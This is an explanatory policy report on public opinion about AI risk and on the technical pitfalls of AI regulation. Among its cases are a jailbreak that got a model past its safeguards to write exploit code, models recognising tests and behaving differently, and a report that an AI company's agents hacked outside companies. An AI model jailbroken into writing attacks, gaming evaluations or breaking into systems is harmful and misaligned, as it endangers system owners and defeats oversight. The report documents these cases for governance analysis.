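The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the survey is useful for checking whether opinions are stable. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be due to chance. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, a change too large to be due to chance.

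A total can stay steady while people change sides in equal numbers, so the researchers also compared each person's two answers. They used a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answer doesn't help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI. People's views about the future of AI were about as consistent as their reports of their own habits, although the habits themselves can change in four months. The correlation for data centres was lower, at 0.55. The researchers didn't report one for the question about regulation.

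The second round ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked outside companies. Opinion did not jump after that news. In late September, 53% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Concern has grown over a longer period, since the share was 44% in April 2025. Pew Research Center found a smaller rise in the share who were more concerned than excited about AI, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later.

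*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two Swiss surveys about whether people would accept AI in several kinds of decision. The first surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and the second surveyed 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after its release. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to humans rose from 18% to 26%. The researchers can't prove that ChatGPT caused this, but if it did, people were responding to a real change in the technology. Opinion that responds to such changes is a better guide for policy than opinion that stays the same whatever AI can do.

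### What changes people's minds

A single evening event at Harvard in March 2026 made some people more worried about extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, including on points against his view, before the audience asked questions.

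In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. These respondents estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies go largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People picked from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range in their calculations. The range from 40% to 60% counted as 50% and the next one up as 70%, so the median could not rise by less than 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 kept the same answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

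After about an hour of hearing mainly from one side, those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than average.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and was already far more worried than AI researchers. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, researchers answered almost the same question, without the condition about companies going unimpeded, and their median estimate was 5% and their average 16.2%. Soares also gave the talk and was one of the two people who studied its effect. There was no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates simply because they thought the organisers expected it. The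 study gives good reason to think that newcomers' estimates are easy to change, at least for an evening, but those estimates don't measure what the public believes.

Word choice may matter less than the facts and arguments. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid Americans to read several pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Among the 718 people in these groups, humanlike language made little or no immediate difference to views on safety testing or AI's effect on society, although critics often argue that such language misleads the public.

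Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which shows how many times better the results fit a real change than no change. It was about 147,000 for the change in views of AI's effect on society and 37 for a fall in confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether fear of losing control of AI had changed, even though that was one of the dangers critics would expect such articles to exaggerate.

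Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the result on testing needs some caution. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, that could explain part of the fall. If the fall is real, frightening people may weaken their support for the safety tests that most of them now want, and make a ban look like the only option. The experiment measured opinions immediately after the reading, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

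A deliberative poll gives people more time and a wider range of arguments than an ordinary poll. Organisers survey a random sample before and after its members study and discuss a question, and usually compare them with a control group that did neither. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025, with 202 participants and 273 controls nationally, and 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado. At these sizes, a simple comparison of final answers can reliably detect differences of about nine points or more nationally and about eighteen or more in Colorado.

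The participants discussed proposals from Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The law covers predictive software but not generative AI, let alone AGI. Someone can have a well-informed opinion on whether a landlord must explain a rejected application and have no view on whether a developer should let an AI train its successor.

Another Stanford forum, in November 2025, was about AI agents. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, 503 people from the United States and India took part, and the partners included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with a commercial interest in agents. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but became open to it if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Many of them, like many of the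 American voters who preferred standards to a ban, seem to object to AI without protections more than to AI itself.

Information can also make people less worried. In a deliberative experiment by Arnesen and colleagues (listed in Stanford CDDRL's research), participants who learned about particular uses of AI in public decisions became more supportive of them. The people at Harvard became more afraid after hearing about extinction. A deliberative poll on AGI could raise or lower worry depending on its briefing papers, so the organisers would need papers that both Yudkowsky and Belrose accepted as fair.

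### Where the public and specialists differ

Experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but they don't want less regulation. In 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Pew's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* shows that 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more about the government doing too little to regulate AI than about it doing too much. This makes it hard to attribute the public's demand for regulation to a misunderstanding that education would correct.

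Using AI a lot seems to slightly reduce people's demand for government action. In the summer round of Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Heavy users who thought so were still a clear majority, and the difference may partly reflect the kind of person who takes up AI early.

The public could be wrong about the size of the danger and still right to want precautions. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 5%, a tenth of the Harvard audience's initial estimate. But even a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. Whether a given rule is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk and what its drawbacks are, and polls can't measure either.

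*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that American adults expect less of AI in the near future than staff at Anthropic do. This suggests that public fear of AI does not come from overestimating what it will soon be able to do. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the study surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff in August, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

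Among both Anthropic's staff and ordinary workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The main difference was that the staff expected AI to improve faster. If ordinary workers came to share that forecast, they might well become more worried about jobs. The staff know the models well, but they have a stake in the company's success, so their forecast could be too high. The survey doesn't cover how either group thinks governments should regulate AI.

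The public's forecasts also vary with the question. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. Fewer people in the other survey expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery, though a superhuman AI should be capable of one. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, and many respondents had probably never thought about either date. A government planning when AGI rules should take effect would do better to consult forecasters.

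### Dread, repetition and values

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides. Two groups of qualities explained much of what frightened them. The first, which he called dread, is high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, could cause a catastrophe, or puts people at risk who don't get the benefits. The second, unfamiliarity, is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to cause harm. The more dread people felt about a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings mostly followed expected annual deaths.

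AGI has almost every quality on both lists. As one would expect, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. People would probably dread AGI whether or not it was dangerous, so their fear doesn't seem to be evidence that it is. But specialists who estimate its danger are also relying on judgement, because they have no records of deaths to check their estimates against, as the experts in Slovic's research did. It is also sensible to care about the possibility of a catastrophe, and Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that experts' death counts left out.

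The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried more about public fear. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) describes how this habit can spread alarm through a society. One person voices a fear, others take it as evidence and repeat it, and each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind. Some people who doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid looking callous, so agreement seems wider than it is. Campaigners and journalists can start the process on purpose, and politicians then come under pressure to act on a small risk.

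One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, where they argued that public alarm far exceeded the evidence that residents were ill. A chemical company had buried thousands of tons of waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, and a school and houses were later built on and around the site. In 1978, after newspaper reports and a campaign by residents, the state declared a health emergency. The government eventually moved hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up old waste sites across the country. A 2008 follow-up by New York's health department found no overall rise in cancer, but more birth defects than expected among some of the residents' children, so the fear was probably exaggerated, though it had some basis.

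Kuran and Sunstein accepted that such campaigns can do good when people are ignoring a real danger. To limit the harm, they wanted more scientific review of proposed rules and a congressional committee that would compare risks, so that officials could resist a brief panic.

General concern about AI doesn't look much like a cascade so far. It has risen over several years, and it barely moved between March and September 2026 despite the escapes. Opposition to local data centres looks more like one, since it grew by 12 points in four months, though people may also have learned about real plans for their own towns. The availability heuristic can also produce too little fear. There has never been an AGI catastrophe, so people who judge risk by the examples they remember may underestimate this one until it happens.

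In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and two other colleagues reviewed a later book in which Sunstein again wanted experts to shield policy from public fear. They countered that people tend to believe in the dangers that fit their idea of a good society. Someone who distrusts big business readily accepts that industry pollutes, while someone who values free enterprise doubts it. If fears partly express values, an agency that overrules them as mistakes may be imposing its own values on everyone else. Sunstein replied that governments should respect people's values but needn't follow their errors about facts.

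The disagreement matters for AGI because Kahan's account predicts that information can polarize people. In an experiment on nanotechnology he and his colleagues published in 2009, Americans with different values had similar views of its risks until they read balanced information about it. The more egalitarian and community-minded readers then saw more risk, while the more individualistic and hierarchical ones saw more benefit. Teaching voters about AGI might have the same effect on those who haven't yet connected it with their politics.

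So far, Americans divide by party much more on some questions about AI than on others. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate it, though some people may have been judging the Republican president then in office. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no clear difference to support for regulating AI across the seven countries they studied.

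## How rules go wrong when regulators lack technical knowledge

Most voters want AI companies to meet outside safety standards. To turn that wish into a rule, somebody has to decide which models it covers, what their developers must do, and what counts as proof that they did it. People without technical knowledge can go wrong here in four ways:

- They can cover the wrong systems, burdening harmless models and missing dangerous ones.
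- They can require something that nobody can do, such as building a model that no user can ever trick.
- They can accept evidence that proves nothing, which creates false assurance.
- They can enforce a sound rule badly, for example by punishing a trivial fault and overlooking a serious one.

A legislature can amend a bad definition, but if it has required a test that doesn't exist, it can only wait for someone to invent it or withdraw the requirement. Officials may also adopt a rule they know is flawed because a company lobbied for it or a compromise depended on it, and hiring engineers won't fix that.

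### Counting operations

The compute threshold is the most common way of deciding which models a frontier AI law covers. Developers train a language model on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

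training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in California and New York. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 9 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. The formula also matches an official example in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

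Regulators can also estimate how much computation a developer uses by counting chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about a year to perform 10^26 operations. A company that rents out computers can make this estimate without seeing the model, so officials have a way to check what a developer tells them.

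Maldonado says in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration introduced it in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

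### How a capable model stays below the line

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computing. If the same ratio held for a frontier model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, its student would need only 6 × 10^24. Under a law that counted only the student's own training, the student would fall below even the EU's threshold. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the reduction may be smaller for frontier models.

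If the same company trains both models, the law still covers that company because of the teacher. The gap matters more when somebody else makes the student, perhaps by training it on the teacher's answers. New York's legislators knew about this problem, since their original act covered distilled models. According to Maldonado, the amendments of March 2026 replaced that provision with California's wording. The change made the two states' laws more alike, but it was a political compromise rather than a failure to understand distillation.

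Operations also differ in how much they improve a model. OpenAI probably made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of difficult science questions and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computing used for GPT-4o's initial training. The same amount of additional ordinary training would have changed the score very little.

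A company can also improve results after training by using more computing each time someone runs the model. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and an attacker can check each attempt by running it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The extra attempts make the model much more dangerous to the software's owner without any more training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the threshold rules of the EU, the Biden administration and the UK placed no duties on the computing used to run a model.

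Many techniques for inference scaling, which gives a trained model more computing when it is used, stop helping after a while, so someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times more computing might waste most of it (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*). Repeated attempts also help much less when nobody can tell which answer is right. A threshold on training compute therefore still separates weak models from strong ones, though less sharply than it did in 2023.

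### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, called fixed thresholds for computing power "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Heim and Koessler accept that computing power is a crude proxy for danger but think she misunderstands what a threshold should do. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely. The developer of such a model would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which precautions were needed.

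The main argument for a threshold based on computing is that a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before there is a model to test. Training with less computing to avoid the rule also generally produces a weaker model. And since computing costs money, a threshold exempts most small companies.

If models above the threshold need only a cheap initial assessment, legislators can set the threshold low and accept that most of the models it covers are harmless. But somebody has to read the assessments, and the American testing centre's $10 million budget would provide only $50,000 for each of 200 models, with nothing left for research.

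It isn't obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time, because more efficient training makes a given number of operations more dangerous, while experience may show that models just above the threshold are harmless. Legislators have built in several ways to correct mistakes. In the EU, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament. California requires an annual review of its definition.

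Regulators who have the power to update a rule may still not use it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. The Commission had the legal power and plenty of advice, so technical ignorance is not a good explanation for the delay. Companies also need to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and every change makes that harder.

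### Tests that prove little

A model can pass a required safety test and still be dangerous. Suppose a rule requires 300 attempts to extract weapon instructions from a model, and the model passes if every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, or about 10,000 successes in a million attempts, the model would still have a 5% chance of passing, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If the true rate were one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts to reduce the chance of passing to 5%.

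Even that calculation assumes that the testers' attempts resemble real attacks, but real attackers can look for a method the testers never thought of. Tests for loss of control have another weakness. Researchers have found that models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. An official who doesn't know this could take "no failures in 300 tests" as much stronger evidence than it is.

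Specialists can create false assurance too if nobody checks their work. The June 2026 executive order directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to set a classified standard for dangerous hacking abilities and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside experts to catch errors. The NSA has some of the best computer security specialists in the world, but if its test missed an important kind of attack, outsiders could not tell. The Federation proposes sending in assessors from government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

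Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass. Jake Taylor, who set up the American testing centre, replies that the algorithms protecting government secrets are public, and that people trust them because anyone can look for flaws (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). The comparison works better for test methods than for individual questions. A government could publish how it tests for hacking ability, including the test's known weaknesses, and keep the tasks secret.

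### California's veto

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. One of his reasons was that it could give false assurance. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to hire outside auditors from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued them.

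Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, such as one involving critical decisions or sensitive data.

These are real weaknesses of a compute threshold, but they don't fully explain the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of where people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 relies on publication and reporting, and drops the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the duty of care.

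OpenAI, Google, Meta, prominent investors and several Democratic members of Congress from California had opposed SB 1047. Lobbying and worry about the state's largest industry are therefore plausible causes of the governor's veto, though nobody can show which argument persuaded him. Ignorance is a less plausible cause because he had heard from leading specialists on both sides. More expertise would not have settled the question for him, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, also well-known researchers, opposed it.

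The bill also contained a technical mistake, which legislators later corrected. Critics pointed out that a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so the bill's shutdown requirement would have made it impossible to release downloadable models legally. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, narrowed the requirement to copies the developer controls. He could fix the problem without being an engineer, but only because engineers read the draft and told him about it.

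### Delays in Colorado and Europe

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it but published his reservations about its effect on innovation, and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Talks broke down in August 2025, largely over how to divide liability between the companies that build such software and those that use it. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and later replaced it.

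Builders and users in Colorado both understood that the more responsibility builders took, the less users would have, and each side wanted the other to take it. This looks much more like a conflict of interests than a technical misunderstanding. The act did not concern AGI, but a legislature assigning liability for an AGI accident will face the same conflict with far more money at stake.

The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. Most of these duties were due in August 2026. The new dates are December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. National Law Review reports that the EU did not delay duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

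The official explanation is partly technical. The law set broad requirements and left standards bodies to write the detailed methods for meeting them. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Companies would have had to comply before the detailed methods were available. The lawmakers also admitted that their definition of a "safety component" was unclear and risked classifying harmless software as high-risk.

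Technical specialists were writing the standards, but this did not prevent the delay. Legislators had underestimated how long the work would take. Lobbying also mattered. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the American government was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules. The late standards gave the EU a good reason for a delay that many companies already wanted.

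### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations to help them defend their computers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

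Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. At 1 p.m. on June 12, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

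A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos, even inside the United States and even if the person worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone the night the letter arrived, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30.

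The two sides disagree about how much warning the government gave. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered exporting Fable a security threat. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it (Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

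They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She thought the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that someone defending a computer system would ask. The government hasn't published an evaluation that would let outsiders check either claim.

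Export controls were a poor tool against the danger, whatever it was. They are designed for things that cross borders, but a frontier model usually stays on its developer's servers while people use it over the internet (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The letter sorted users by nationality, which is a bad guide to who might attack a hospital or a bank. As a result, Anthropic's own foreign engineers needed a licence, but an American criminal would not have.

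The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked it.

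Officials reportedly insisted at first on safeguards that nobody could get past. Many security experts told Herrera and Nolan that no known method can do this. The government eventually accepted a new filter that, by Anthropic's account, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The episode led to an additional safeguard, but people who were using the tool to find and repair flaws lost access to it for more than two weeks.

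Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick which technical evaluations he had based his decision on and whether other models had the same abilities (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not formally reviewed it and didn't need to.

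The government did have people who could judge the jailbreak. The American testing centre seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its findings had little influence, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Ignorance may still have played a part, since the people who made the decision had not run the tests.

Politics probably mattered more. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic because the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and had labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation no American business had received before. There was also a real security concern. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. Lutnick's letter cited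 possible use by military intelligence in China or Russia, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether lobbying played a part. Amazon competes with Anthropic in some markets, but it has invested at least $13 billion in the company, and nobody has shown that Jassy wanted the models shut down. His warning may have been an honest report that gave officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted to do.

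If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, acting within a day could have prevented attacks, and no law gave them a better way to act. A clear legal process for blocking unsafe models, which Anthropic says it supports, would have required officials to state the danger. The company could then have shown them, before hundreds of millions of people lost access, that weaker models did the same thing.

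### What governments know

The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer includes a government loan that brings the centre's funding this year to about $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that amount. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

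The centre has lacked stable leadership as well as money. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while they carried out the new executive order. Anthropic says the centre's researchers consider Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but the public can't check this because the centre no longer publishes its findings.

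Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and staff than the EU's AI Office, but it can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and the AI Office does this work for it. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff, many of them lawyers, economists and administrators, to oversee a law that covers much more than frontier models. A panel of independent scientists can warn it about dangerous models.

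The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical subjects such as nuclear waste and genetic engineering. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw the office, which had about 140 staff and a budget of around $20 million when a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. Republicans wanted to cut Congress's own spending, and critics said the reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work. Some also thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, and its doubts about Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan had angered his supporters.

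Congress has since expanded technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office, its spending watchdog, and can consult outside researchers. But a legislator with a question about a draft AI bill may find it quicker to ask a company, which is one way companies end up writing the rules.

### Does hiring specialists help?

Some evidence suggests that better-funded specialists find more faults. Transformer notes that the published safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute, which has the larger budget, and none found by the American centre. This isn't a fair comparison, because the American centre may have reported faults privately and companies choose what to publish.

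Specialists also need access to developers. Taylor writes that the American centre began with a small, excellent team that lacked the money and access to work inside frontier developers. He thinks this was a mistake, and that evaluators should measure a model while it is being built, as chip makers check a wafer at each step. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have made the link sooner, although OpenAI's own experts did not.

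The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues, who also ran the auditing trial in Gujarat, worked with the state's regulator to increase inspections at randomly chosen factories, but pollution barely fell. The researchers estimated that inspections the officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. The random inspections did less because they didn't use the officials' knowledge of which factories to inspect.

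Those inspectors had years of experience with local factories and could measure what came out of a chimney. AI evaluators have far fewer past failures to learn from, and the most dangerous faults may be ones nobody has seen. Experts who advise governments sometimes join AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047, is joining Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. A regulator can pay more to keep its specialists, but it may not use their findings. In June 2026 the American government already employed people who had tested Fable, and the decision to shut it down didn't depend on their results.

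## What public demand and safety rules have changed so far

Public opinion can make AGI safer only if it leads legislators to pass laws or companies to act voluntarily, and developers then change how they build and test their models. There is some evidence about each step, though much of it is less than a year old.

### Does the public get what it wants?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested how closely American policy follows public opinion. They collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared the influence of middle-income people, high-income people and several dozen interest groups. High-income people and interest groups each had a clear effect on policy, but the views of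 middle-income people had almost none after accounting for the other two.

Critics replied that rich and middle-income people usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's method could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get what they want, but argue that this may happen only because the wealthy want it too.

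People with high incomes seem to agree with everyone else about AI safety rules. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, they also preferred safety to innovation, though by a smaller margin. But in Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80% of the public favoured happened within four years only about 43% of the time. By that record, the 86% of Americans who want independent safety standards for AI have a less than even chance of getting them from the federal government by 2030.

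### The fight over state laws

Much of Congress's work on AI has been deciding whether to stop states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Governors and state attorneys general, many of them Republicans, objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The senators were less united than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn led the effort to remove it because she wanted to protect state laws on children's safety online and on AI imitations of musicians. Frontier safety laws survived because they were in the same bill as more popular laws.

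Republican leaders then tried to put a ban into the annual defence bill and failed again. President Trump issued a preemption order in December 2025, but it exempted state laws on child safety and data centres, two of the AI subjects that anger voters most. It did not exempt state laws on severe accidents, which the administration wanted to remove and could now target without a fight over children.

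So far the states have kept their laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules for frontier AI developers, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and finds signs of a consensus among the states on published safety frameworks.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislature weakened SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, after pressure from the technology industry. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. This fits Gilens and Page's finding about the influence of interest groups.

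### What $79 million bought

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) describes two rival networks and puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

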